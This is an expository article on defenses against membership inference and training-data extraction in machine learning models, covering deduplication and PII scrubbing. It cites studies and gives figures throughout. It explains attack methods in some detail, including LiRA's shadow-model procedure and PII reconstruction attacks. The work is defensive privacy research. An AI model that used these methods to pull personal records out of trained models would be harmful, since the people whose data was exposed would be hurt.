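# Empirical Defenses Against Training-Data Extraction and Membership Inference, and What They Cost

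## What models leak and how a defense is judged

Training-data leakage occurs when a machine learning model reveals information about the records it was trained on. It takes two main forms. In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record works out whether it was in the training set. In training-data extraction, the attacker gets the model to output text or other data from its training set. Developers can defend against both in many ways, from deleting repeated text before training to filtering the finished model's outputs. Most of these methods are heuristic defenses, also called empirical defenses, which reduce measured leakage but carry no mathematical guarantee. Training with differential privacy is the exception, because it provides a proof that no single record can change the model much.

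Revealing only that someone's record was in the training set can harm them. Suppose a hospital trains a model only on patients with one disease and lets outsiders query it. If an insurer holds someone's medical record and can tell from the model's outputs that the record was in the training set, it learns that the person has the disease.

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) demonstrated extraction in a small experiment. They added one sentence, "My social security number is 078-05-1120", to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a language model on the result. When they gave the model the sentence up to "078-" and had it continue with the most likely character each time, it produced the remaining digits.

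### Why training leaves a trace

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss on the training records. Loss measures how far the model's predictions are from the right answers. Loss on other records falls only to the extent that the model has learned patterns they share with the training records. So on average, a model has lower loss on its training records (members) than on comparable records it wasn't trained on (non-members). When the gap is large, the model has overfitted.

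Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, proved that an attacker can use the gap between a model's training and test accuracy to infer membership. The attacker labels every correctly classified record a member and every misclassified one a non-member. The attack's advantage, which is the share of members it correctly identifies minus the share of non-members it wrongly labels as members, equals the accuracy gap. Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, trained an image classifier that was 99.97% accurate on its training images and 87.91% accurate on new ones, so even this simple attack would have an advantage of about 12 percentage points. The attacks they ran, which also used the model's confidence, had an advantage of 22 percentage points.

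Yeom and colleagues also proved that overfitting is sufficient for leakage but not necessary. The social security experiment also suggests that it isn't necessary. That model had about 600,000 parameters, too few to store its training text verbatim, and the researchers stopped training where loss on held-out text was lowest. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) compared many classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small images in ten classes. In some pairs with identical gaps between training and test accuracy, one model was 100 times as vulnerable as the other.

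Models that generalize well leak information mostly about unusual records. Khalil and colleagues found that the exposed images in such models tended to be outliers, far from the typical image of their class. No general pattern helps a model classify an outlier correctly, so it has to fit that record individually. Theoretical work begun by Vitaly Feldman suggests that some memorization of this kind may be necessary for the best accuracy, which is a reason to expect defenses to reduce accuracy.

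### From a loss threshold to LiRA

In the simplest membership attack, the attacker computes the model's loss on a record and calls the record a member if the loss is below a threshold that is the same for every record. But any competent classifier has low loss on an easy record, such as a clear photograph of a car, whether or not that record was in its training set. When Carlini and colleagues ran this attack on a CIFAR-10 model, it was right 60% of the time overall, but it was reliable only for identifying non-members. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the evidence of membership should have been strongest, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, which it called non-members, it was right every time.

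The same researchers built the likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, to judge each record against its own standard. It works as follows.

1. The attacker gathers data similar to the target's training data and trains many shadow models on random subsets of it. Half of these models have the record in question in their training set, and half do not.
2. The attacker queries every shadow model with the record and notes p, the probability it assigns to the correct label. Raw probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, so the attacker rescales them to φ(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), which roughly follows a bell curve.
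3. The attacker fits one Gaussian to the scores from the models trained with the record, with mean μ_in and variance σ²_in, and another to the scores from the models trained without it, with mean μ_out and variance σ²_out.
4. The attacker queries the target model, computes its score s in the same way, and takes the likelihood ratio:

Λ = N(s; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(s; μ_out, σ²_out)

5. If Λ is above a chosen threshold, the attacker declares the record a member. Raising the threshold means fewer accusations and fewer mistakes.

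As a hypothetical example, suppose an odd-looking image's scores average 6 when it is in the training data and 2 when it is not, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A target score of 5 is then about 55 times as likely if the image was a member. For an easy image, the averages might be 6 and 5.8, with the same standard deviation. A target score of 6 then gives a ratio of only 1.02, which is almost no evidence of membership. A single loss threshold would still flag the easy image first, because its score is higher.

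LiRA takes a lot of compute. Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models for most of their experiments, though they found little benefit beyond 64, and the same shadow models can be reused for every record in a dataset. They also described an offline version that takes less compute. It trains shadow models only on data without the record, then estimates how unlikely such a high score would be for a non-member. For image models, the attacker can also query shifted and mirrored copies of the picture, which raises the success rate because training often uses such copies.

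### Counting confident accusations

The basic measures of a membership inference attack are the true positive rate (TPR), the share of members that the attacker correctly identifies, and the false positive rate (FPR), the share of non-members that the attacker wrongly labels as members. Both depend on the threshold the attacker sets for labeling an example a member. Researchers commonly report the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%, where the attacker mislabels at most 1 non-member in 1,000.

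Suppose an attack with a TPR of 4% at an FPR of 0.1% is run on 500 members and 500 non-members. On average, it correctly flags 20 members and wrongly flags half a non-member, so anyone it flags was almost certainly in the training set. Yet its overall accuracy is (20 + 499.5) / 1,000, or about 52%, close to random guessing, because it misses the other 480 members. A TPR of 4% is realistic. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) reports about that rate for LiRA over the whole of CIFAR-10, an average that hides a few far more exposed images.

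Another common summary, the AUC, has the same weakness. It is the chance that the attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. It averages over all thresholds, including those at which the attack would label most non-members as members. Carlini and colleagues found that the loss threshold and LiRA were close in accuracy on CIFAR-10, at 59.4% and 63.8%, but at an FPR of 0.1% the loss threshold identified no members and LiRA identified 8.4%. A defense tested only against the older loss-threshold attack and scored by accuracy could therefore look far safer than it was.

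Even at a low FPR, many accusations can be wrong if members are rare. Suppose the attacker in the example above tests 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are members. The attacker then makes 40 correct accusations and 99 false ones. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) tested LiRA with thresholds set from shadow models alone, as a real attacker would have to set them, aiming for an FPR of 0.001%. Against a CIFAR-10 model trained with standard measures against overfitting, about 91% of LiRA's accusations were correct when one candidate in ten was a member, and about 67% when one in a hundred was. The flagged records also varied considerably between training runs. These problems matter more for estimating the harm a real attacker could do than for comparing defenses, because an auditor knows who the members are and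 can set the threshold exactly.

Language models are harder targets for membership inference. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters to run LiRA on them. The AUC stayed below 0.7 when models were trained for a single pass on a dataset of the usual size for the model. Repeating data raised the AUC, from 0.620 to 0.744 for a 44-million-parameter model trained for two passes on half as much data. Because AUC is an average, a minority of documents could still be exposed even when it is low.

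### The prefix-and-suffix test for extraction

Extraction needs a separate measure, and the usual one comes from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). A string s is extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contain some k-token prefix p followed by s, and the model outputs s when prompted with p under greedy decoding. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model processes, and greedy decoding picks the most likely token at every step.

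The tester takes a 100-token passage from the training data, gives the model the first 50 tokens, and checks whether its next 50 match the source exactly. Fifty tokens are about 25 words in these data, more than a typical English sentence, so chance matches are uncommon. To check for them, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on a different dataset. It completed about 6% correctly, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a similar-sized model trained on the source text completed 40%.

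The result depends heavily on the length of the prefix. The 6-billion-parameter model in the study reproduced 33% of the test passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450, so a model that passes the test with short prompts may still have memorized the text. These percentages don't apply to the whole training set, because the researchers deliberately filled the sample with repeated text. They estimated that the model had memorized at least 1% of the whole set. Extractability also rose with model size and with the number of times a passage was repeated.

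The test assumes access to the training data, so it is more a tool for auditors than a model of a typical attack. An earlier attack on GPT-2 that did not use such prompts found only about 600 memorized passages. Extraction and membership inference tests also can't substitute for each other, because Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could extract a passage and how well membership inference worked on it.

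### Adaptive attacks and canaries

An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defense it faces. The defense called confidence masking scrambles a model's confidence scores but leaves the predicted label unchanged. LiRA relies on those scores and will do badly, but a label-only attack, which uses only the predicted label, is unaffected. A developer who tested only with ordinary LiRA would wrongly conclude that the model had stopped leaking. A low leakage figure for a heuristic defense therefore means little until someone has tried an attack designed to break that particular defense.

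A canary is a record that a tester plants in the training data in order to measure how much the most exposed records leak. *The Secret Sharer* introduced the method for text. Its authors planted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" and then ranked it by likelihood among all the sentences of the same form with other digits. The comparison has to be with equivalent sentences, because a language model will find a nursery rhyme more probable than a string of random words whether or not either was in its training data. They turned the rank into a score, the exposure:

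exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the planted one)

Nine random digits give a billion possible canaries, so a rank of 1 means an exposure of about 30, and a rank in the middle of the list means an exposure of 1. The planted number ranked first. The measure is still in use. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies it to codes planted in fine-tuning data. It can detect a slight rise in a code's likelihood even if the model never outputs that code.

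For image classifiers, the standard canary is a mislabeled image, such as a picture of a frog with the label "truck". If the tester picks the wrong labels at random, the model has no pattern to learn and can fit each label only by memorizing that record. Aerni and colleagues add that learning one canary should not help the model fit the others. A few hundred photographs of boats on land would not meet this requirement, because boats on land would stop being unusual. Random labels avoid this problem, and a small number of them barely affects accuracy. In their LiRA study, Carlini and colleagues inserted 1,000 mislabeled images into CIFAR-10 and found them much easier to detect than ordinary images. Mislabeled images do not suit every defense, however, since a training method that does not use labels will not memorize wrong ones.

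### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy replaces the question of which attacks a model has survived with a limit on all of them. Let M be a randomized training procedure, and let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in one record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε (written as epsilon in the text) means a stronger guarantee. The usual way to provide this guarantee for neural networks is DP-SGD, which limits each record's influence on every training step and adds random noise.

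The definition translates directly into the measures used above. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) states it as a constraint on an attacker's two kinds of error, false accusations and missed members, from which it follows that

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

Under differential privacy with ε = 1, a negligible δ and an FPR of 0.1%, no attacker can identify a given member more than 0.27% of the time. With ε = 8, the guarantee permits a TPR above 99.9%, so it rules out almost nothing. A real attack on such a model may still perform far below that limit, but then the evidence for safety comes from measuring attacks, as with any heuristic defense. The guarantee also covers only one record at a time. Carlini and colleagues note in their study of extraction that this makes it ineffective against memorization of text that appears in many records.

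Defenses can act on the data, the training process or the output. The measured drawbacks in the table come from tests by Khalil and colleagues on Purchase100, a benchmark of shopping records. The undefended model in those tests had a test accuracy of 87.5%.

| Acts on | Defense | Attack it is meant to stop | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Removing repeated text | Extraction | Computing time to search the dataset |
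| Data | Scrubbing personal information | Extraction of names, numbers and addresses | Lost or altered text |
| Training | Regularization and early stopping | Membership inference | Slight gain in accuracy when mild (89.3% to 89.6%); large loss when strong (76.2%) |
| Training | Changing how a language model learns, to reduce memorization | Extraction | Possibly worse text prediction |
| Training | Training a second model that never sees the private records | Membership inference | Training more than one model |
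| Training | DP-SGD | Both | Accuracy of 61.2% and about three times the training time, at ε = 2.38 |
| Output | Hiding or altering confidence scores | Membership inference | Less informative scores for users |
| Output | Blocking verbatim text | Extraction | A check on every output; blocked quotations |
| Output | Refusal training | Extraction through a chatbot | Refusals of harmless requests |

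## Removing duplicated text from training data

Language models are far more likely to reproduce a passage that appears many times in their training data than one that appears once, and text collected from the web contains many repeats. Deduplication deletes the extra copies before training. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found duplicates in all four standard English datasets they examined in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*. In C4, a collection of 360 million web documents, one 61-word passage about wedding design appeared 61,036 times. C4's creators had already removed identical paragraphs, so the passage presumably survived inside paragraphs that differed elsewhere.

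Many repeats come from templates, such as flight advertisements that differ only in cities and dates. Others are news stories that several sites publish with slightly different formatting. Lee and colleagues built one tool to find passages that repeat exactly and another to find nearly identical documents.

### Finding exact repeats with suffix arrays

Comparing every passage in a large dataset with every other would take far too long. A deduplication tool can avoid this by building a suffix array. It joins all the documents into one long sequence and alphabetically sorts every suffix, which is the text from a given position to the end. Suffixes that start with the same passage end up next to each other, so a single pass through the sorted list finds every repeat.

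The word "banana" has six suffixes, which sort as follows.

| Sorted suffix | Position of its first letter |
|---|---|
| a | 6 |
| ana | 4 |
| anana | 2 |
| banana | 1 |
| na | 5 |
| nana | 3 |

The neighbors "ana" and "anana" share their first three letters, so "ana" occurs twice in the word, starting at letters 2 and 4. If the tool looks for repeats of at least three letters, it finds only this one.

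Lee and colleagues set the minimum match length for real text at 50 tokens. When two documents share a passage at least that long, the tool deletes it from one and leaves the rest of both intact. The running time grows linearly with the size of the dataset, and the array takes 8 bytes of memory per token.

### Finding near-duplicate documents with hashing

Suppose two flight advertisements of 100 tokens each are identical except for the departure city at token 34 and the destination at token 67. Their longest identical run is 33 tokens, so a search for 50-token repeats misses them. Lee and colleagues catch such pairs with MinHash, a form of locality-sensitive hashing, which gives similar items matching codes. MinHash treats each document as a set of n-grams, here runs of five tokens, and estimates how much two sets A and B overlap. The measure of overlap is the Jaccard index:

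J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Each advertisement contains 96 five-token runs. Changing one token alters the five runs that include it, so the two advertisements share 86 runs and contain 106 distinct runs in total. Their Jaccard index is 86/106, or about 0.81.

Calculating this for every pair of documents would again take too long. MinHash instead uses a hash function to turn each run into an effectively random number, and keeps the smallest number for each document. The probability that two documents have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard index. Lee and colleagues used 9,000 of these numbers per document, in 450 groups of 20, and treated two documents as a possible match if all 20 numbers agreed in at least one group. For two documents with a Jaccard index of s, the probability of this is

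1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

The probability is more than 99% for the two advertisements. If four well-spaced tokens differed instead of two, the index would fall to 0.655 and the probability to about 9%. The tool then checks each possible match by counting the edits needed to turn one document into the other. It treats them as duplicates if the number of edits is less than 20% of the longer document's length. The advertisements need only two edits per 100 tokens, so they count as duplicates.

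MinHash flagged 3% of the documents in C4 as near-duplicates, and exact matching flagged 7% of its tokens as part of repeated passages. In RealNews, a dataset of news articles, the figures were 14% and 19%. The two methods find much of the same material, since 77% of the documents that MinHash removed from C4 also contained an exact 50-token repeat.

Hashing can also match documents that aren't duplicates. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) reports that SimHash, a different hashing method, wrongly matched long documents in a multilingual dataset. The dataset's builders used suffix arrays instead for documents over 6,000 characters, and found that about 22% of the data was duplicated. Some developers run both kinds of search. *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes a pipeline that first removes near-duplicate documents with MinHash and then deletes repeated passages from the rest.

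### How much deduplication reduces leakage

An attacker without access to the training data can attempt extraction by generating a large amount of text from the model, then using a membership inference score to pick out the parts copied from the training data. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) measured how duplication affects both steps.

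"Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models" (Kandpal et al., 2022) counted how often each 100-character sequence occurred in the training data of several models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and how often the models generated it. Sequences that occurred 10 times in the training data came up about 1,000 times as often in the models' output as those that occurred once. The rise was steep across different sequence lengths, model sizes and sampling methods. Removing nine of a sequence's ten copies should therefore reduce how often a model reproduces it by much more than a factor of ten.

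Kandpal and colleagues generated a million samples from each of two 1.5-billion-parameter models that Lee's team had trained, one on the original C4 and the other on C4 with exact repeats removed.

| Measure | Original C4 | Deduplicated C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Different 400-character training passages generated | 1,427,212 | 68,090 |
| AUC of the compression score | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| AUC of the lowercase score | 0.86 | 0.68 |
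| AUC of the reference-model score | 0.88 | 0.87 |

The model trained on deduplicated data reproduced about 20 times less training text. Each of the three membership scores compares the model's perplexity on a passage with an estimate of how predictable the passage is in general. For that estimate, the compression score uses the passage's compressed size, the lowercase score uses the model's perplexity on the passage in lowercase, and the reference-model score uses a different model's perplexity on the passage.

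Deduplication weakened the compression and lowercase scores but left the reference-model score almost unchanged. The deduplicated model copied much less, but an attacker using the reference-model score could still tell fairly well which of its outputs were copied. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that the few passages it still reproduced may be unusual and therefore easier to identify. The AUC figures for the two models come from different sets of passages, so they don't isolate the effect of deduplication on any given passage.

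The benefit is smaller against someone who already knows part of the text. Carlini and colleagues ran their prefix-and-suffix test on the same models. Among passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original C4, removing exact repeats from the training data reduced the share that the model completed from 3.6% to 1.2%. For passages with more than about 100 copies, deduplication did not help. The researchers suspect that it missed some versions of these passages, since no practical definition of a duplicate covers every case.

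Studies of naturally repeated text can also mislead, because heavily repeated text tends to differ from other text. Carlini and colleagues found that T5, a model trained to fill in missing words, had memorized more of the passages with about 140 copies than of those with 159 to 196. The passages with fewer copies were mostly blank space, which is easy to predict.

*Hubble* (2025) avoids this problem by inserting chosen passages into the training data at controlled rates. Its core experiment compares eight models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, with or without the insertions. Models memorized a passage less when the same number of copies was spread through a larger dataset, an effect called dilution. The same number of copies could therefore cause little memorization in a very large training run but much more in a small one.

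### What deduplication costs, and when repetition is worth it

Unlike most defenses, deduplication often improves the model. Lee and colleagues found that removing exact repeats from C4 lowered the perplexity of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text by almost 3 points, while repeated training runs of a smaller model differed by only about 1 point. The deduplicated datasets were also up to 19% smaller, which saved more computing time in training than deduplication took. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on language models, describes a newer system that runs MinHash on graphics processors and takes hours where older software took weeks.

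Deduplication can look harmful when the test set overlaps with the original training data. Models trained on deduplicated C4 had higher perplexity on held-out pages that closely matched pages in the original training set, because they had not memorized those pages. Such overlap can greatly lower a model's perplexity. Transformer-XL, an earlier language model, had a perplexity of 10 on test sentences with near-duplicates in its training data and 24 on the others.

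Results on other tasks are also mostly favorable. Gan and colleagues report that models trained on the heavily filtered and deduplicated web pages in the RefinedWeb dataset could outperform models trained on hand-picked sources. They also describe D4, a method of selecting varied documents by meaning, which sped up training and improved accuracy on downstream tasks.

Deduplication is more likely to hurt performance on tasks that depend on remembering text. Kandpal and colleagues point out that answering factual questions without looking anything up can require memorized facts. Lee and colleagues warn that credits and source notes often repeat across documents, so deduplication might delete an attribution while keeping the text it belongs to. Gan and colleagues describe SoftDedup, which keeps duplicates but gives them less weight in training. This preserves more information but leaves the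 copies in the data. Deduplication can also leak a small amount of information, because the presence of one record can determine whether another stays in the training set.

Developers sometimes repeat good text deliberately, most often by training on the whole dataset more than once. Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of passes over the data roughly tripled how often a 117-million-parameter model generated text from its training set, regardless of how many copies of that text the set contained. Extra passes are much safer after deduplication than before it, because the rate is then low enough to stay low even when tripled.

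Repetition makes the most sense when the model needs to recall the material and reproducing it would harm nobody, as with public reference works. It is much harder to justify for customer emails or medical notes, where even a small rise in copying could expose someone. These experiments don't measure how much each extra pass improves accuracy, so we can't tell from them exactly when the leakage starts to outweigh the benefit.

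### Near-copies that survive

Models also memorize passages from nearly identical copies, known as fuzzy duplicates. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) demonstrated this in *Mosaic Memory* with synthetic 100-token passages. They used a different passage for each of 100 public-domain books, inserted ten copies of it into the book, fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books, and ran a membership inference attack on the passages.

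With ten identical copies, the AUC was 0.90. It fell only to 0.87 when the researchers replaced four tokens in each copy except the original, and to 0.68 when they replaced 32, still higher than the 0.59 for a single copy. Four evenly spaced replacements were enough to evade a search for 50-token repeats. MinHash wouldn't reliably catch such passages either, because it compares whole documents and a short passage is only a small part of a book.

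In a larger study, *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much a fuzzy duplicate counts compared with an exact one. They inserted passages into the training data of four existing models from different developers and continued training. They then calculated how many exact copies would produce the same AUC as a given set of fuzzy duplicates. With 10 of 100 tokens replaced, each fuzzy duplicate counted for 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, depending on the model. Even with half the tokens replaced, it counted for 0.13 to 0.19.

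Memorization depended mostly on shared wording. Replacing tokens with words that fit the context produced only slightly more memorization than replacing them with random ones, and paraphrases contributed mainly through the words they shared with the original. A filter meant to reduce memorization should therefore look for overlapping wording, even when small changes interrupt it.

Fuzzy duplicates are common in real training data. Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a large dataset whose creators had already removed near-duplicate documents. They found that a sequence with 1,000 exact duplicates had, on average, another 3,000 duplicates with about 10% of their tokens changed. If each of those counts for at least 0.6 of an exact copy, together they equal at least 1,800 exact copies, and deleting every exact duplicate would leave nearly two-thirds of the effective repetition. This estimate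 is rough because the researchers measured the effect with far fewer copies.

Conversations with chatbots are another likely source of fuzzy duplicates if a developer trains on them. *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (Ntumba, 2026), an article from the researchers' university, gives the example of a team working on a confidential project. One person asks a chatbot to improve an email, another to rewrite some slides and a third to draft talking points. Each request is different enough to pass a duplicate filter, but together they repeat the same details. Stricter filters could catch more of these duplicates but, according to the article, might also remove valuable training data and make the model worse.

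### Text that appears only once

Deduplication keeps one copy of every passage, including any password or medical record that should never have been in the data. It also leaves in place names and addresses that recur in otherwise different passages. Carlini and colleagues found that the fairly small models they studied rarely memorized text that appeared only once, but expected larger models to memorize many passages that appeared only a few times.

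Membership inference can also identify text that appears only once in the training data. Kandpal and colleagues tested their three scores on passages generated by a 345-million-parameter model. For passages that occurred once in the training data, the AUC of every score was close to 0.5, which suggests almost no leakage. Yet at an FPR of 0.1%, the reference-model score identified 10% of these passages, compared with up to 60% of heavily duplicated ones. Differential privacy can protect text that occurs once, but it is weaker on repeated text, so Kandpal and colleagues recommend using deduplication alongside it.

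Some text may be easier for models to memorize because of its content. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Frequency*, studied redundancy, meaning how predictable the words within a passage are, regardless of how many copies exist. They classed about 79% of the memorized passages in their sample as low-redundancy. This fits the idea that models memorize unusual details individually, but the abstract also states that more redundant content is more memorable, which is hard to reconcile with the 79% figure. The study is therefore weak evidence for filtering text by redundancy.

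The Pythia models seem well suited to testing deduplication because their developers trained matching versions on the Pile, a large public text dataset, and on a deduplicated copy of it. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) found that the models trained on the deduplicated copy memorized only slightly less. But their training made one and a half passes over this smaller dataset, so about half of it was used twice, which may have offset some of the benefit.

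In *AttenMIA*, Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026) ran membership inference attacks on the same models. For their own attack, they trained a classifier on labeled examples to tell members from non-members by the model's attention weights, which control how much each token draws on the others. On the GitHub code and Hacker News parts of the MIMIR benchmark, deduplication changed the AUC of their attack and several older ones by at most 0.03. On the GitHub part, their strongest attack had an AUC of about 0.99 with or without deduplication.

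Zaree and colleagues conclude that deduplication alone does little against membership inference. But if the members and non-members differ in date or source, an attack classifier can score well by learning to recognize that difference, even when the model has memorized nothing. Deduplicating the training data would then barely change the attack's AUC.

It isn't established whether MIMIR's members and non-members differ in ways unrelated to training, but the scores are suspiciously high. Perplexity alone gave an AUC of about 0.86 on the GitHub part, while the much more powerful attacks by Hayes and colleagues stayed below 0.7 after ordinary single-pass training. Code may be easier to attack than other text, so this comparison isn't conclusive. A better check would be to run the attack on a model trained on neither the members nor the non-members. If the attack still told them apart, the high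 AUC would reflect differences between the two sets of text and would be little evidence about deduplication.

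## Scrubbing personal information from training data

Deduplication leaves at least one copy of every name, phone number and diagnosis in the training data. Scrubbing is meant to remove the remaining copies. Before training, a program searches the text for personally identifiable information (PII) and deletes or replaces whatever it finds.

Some PII, such as a full name or a phone number, can identify a person by itself. Other details, called quasi-identifiers, do so only in combination. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that gender, birth date and postal code together identify between 63% and 87% of people in the United States. Removing names may therefore not be enough to hide who a text is about.

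### How a scrubber works

A typical scrubber works in three steps.

1. Pattern rules search for PII with a regular format, such as email addresses and phone numbers.
2. An entity tagger, a model trained to recognize the names of people, places and organizations, labels PII that has no fixed format.
3. The scrubber deletes each item it has found or puts something else in its place.

A scrubber can replace personal information with a blank mask, which hides even the type of information, or with a label such as NAME, which keeps more of the meaning. Some scrubbers give each person a unique code and use it throughout the data. This lets a model learn who did what, but it also lets an attacker collect everything the data contain about one person and work out who it is.

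A clinic's records might contain the line "Anna Keller (born 14 March 1981), the only midwife on Fenn Island, takes 10-20 mg of propranolol a day. Phone 555-0142." A scrubber might turn it into "NAME (born DATE), the only midwife on Fenn Island, takes DATE mg of propranolol a day. Phone NUMBER."

The scrubber removed the name, birth date and phone number. It left in the island because its tagger did not label it as a place, and it removed the dose because the tagger labeled it as a date, so a model trained on this line learns nothing about the dose. Masking the island would not have hidden the midwife's identity either, because an island with only one midwife is small enough that anyone who lives there would know who she is. Entity taggers don't detect identifying descriptions like this.

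Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, found both kinds of error when they ran Presidio, a widely used open-source scrubber from Microsoft, on medical and legal conversations containing invented personal details. The table shows the results on the medical set, and those on the legal set were almost identical. Recall is the share of PII that Presidio masked, and precision is the share of masked items that were PII.

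| Type of PII | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phone number | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Person's name | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Web address | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Location | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Date or time | 1.00 | 0.13 |

Presidio caught every date, but about seven in eight of the items it masked as dates were something else. Some were medication quantities mislabeled as birth dates, and others were ZIP codes. It left 38% of locations unmasked, according to Furukawa and Oprea's figures. They write that nearly half stayed unmasked, but the share reaches 47% only if locations masked under the wrong label also count as errors.

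### The first end-to-end test

A tagger's error rate doesn't measure how much PII an attacker can extract from the finished model. Lukas and colleagues were the first to measure this for scrubbing and differential privacy in a complete training pipeline. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which describe people's lives in detail, and ran further tests on corporate emails and reviews of healthcare facilities. They compared undefended models with models trained on scrubbed text, models trained with added noise (DP-SGD) at ε = 8, and models with both defenses. Their scrubber combined two taggers and replaced 21 types of entity with a blank mask.

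They ran three attacks, which differ in what the attacker already knows.

- In extraction, the attacker knows nothing about the training data. The researchers had the model generate about 4 million tokens from an empty prompt and collected all the PII in the output. They ignored anything that GPT-2 also produced before fine-tuning, so that the names of famous people would not count as leaks.
- In reconstruction, the attacker has a sentence with the PII masked and tries to fill in one of the gaps. A public language model first fills any other gaps. The attacker then has the target model continue the text before the gap many times, collects 64 candidates, and tries each one in the full sentence. The answer is the candidate that gives the lowest perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text.
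- In inference, the attacker also has a list of candidates that includes the right one, and picks from it in the same way.

Using the text after the gap lets an attack reconstruct many more names. An earlier attack that used only the text before the gap reconstructed 5.8% of the names from GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), while the new attack reconstructed 18.3%. The full results for that model on the court cases were as follows:

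| Measure | No defense | DP, ε = 8 | Scrubbing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on new text | 9 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| Extraction: share of training PII found | 23% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Extraction: share of collected PII that was real | 30% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Reconstruction accuracy | 18% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Inference accuracy with 100 candidates | 70% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Membership inference AUC | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 |

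Scrubbing appeared to stop all three PII attacks, since an accuracy of 1% with 100 candidates is no better than guessing. But it did much less against membership inference, because most of a sentence remains after scrubbing and the model can still memorize it. Scrubbing would therefore do little to stop an insurer from learning that a patient's record was in a hospital's training set.

Differential privacy, by contrast, reduced membership inference to guessing on average but still leaked some PII, probably because its guarantee is weaker for names that occur in many records. If several colleagues email each other about someone's cancer diagnosis, DP-SGD hides what each email contributed, but the model can still learn the diagnosis from all of them together. Consistent with this explanation, some PII that occurred only once leaked from the undefended models, but none did from those trained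 with DP-SGD.

Lukas and colleagues found that PII appearing twice as often in the training data leaked about twice as often. Kandpal and colleagues found a much steeper rise for repeated passages in general. Lukas and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because they studied PII in fine-tuned models, while Kandpal and colleagues studied arbitrary text in models trained from scratch.

Given these differences, Lukas and colleagues propose combining the defenses to reduce the loss of model utility. They would scrub only the PII that DP-SGD doesn't protect well, such as names that occur many times, and leave the rest in the text, but they did not test this.

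### Why the zeros overstate the protection

Lukas and colleagues used the same taggers to scrub the training data and to look for PII in the output, so their test could detect only the kinds of PII that the scrubber was already good at removing. For example, if the taggers don't recognize Fenn Island as a place, the name stays in the training data and the model may memorize it. If an attacker then gets the model to output the name, the taggers miss it again and the test records no leak.

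A fairer test would use court cases with hand-marked PII. Such a dataset exists, but Lukas and colleagues found its 1,268 cases too few to train a useful model with DP-SGD. Earlier work on that dataset gives an idea of how much a scrubber misses, since a tagger found 84% to 93% of the PII after training on the hand-marked text and 77% without that training.

If a scrubber missed 23% of the PII and an attacker could extract 23% of what remained, the same share as from the undefended model, about 5% of all the PII would leak, compared with 3% under DP-SGD. The comparison is rough because PII that taggers miss may be easier or harder to extract than the rest, and a scrubber with two taggers should miss less than a scrubber with one.

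*LLM-PBE* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2024) later did find some leakage after scrubbing. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on the same court's cases and prompted it with the text before each piece of PII. The model completed 24.2% of the items correctly with no defense, 4.0% after scrubbing and 3.2% with DP-SGD at ε = 8. Part of the 4.0% may be guesswork, since in a related test the model correctly completed 2.6% of locations before any fine-tuning. Membership inference again remained strong after scrubbing, with an AUC of about 0.87 for three of the four attacks, compared with about 0.5 under DP-SGD.

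### Scrubbing a copy after training on the original

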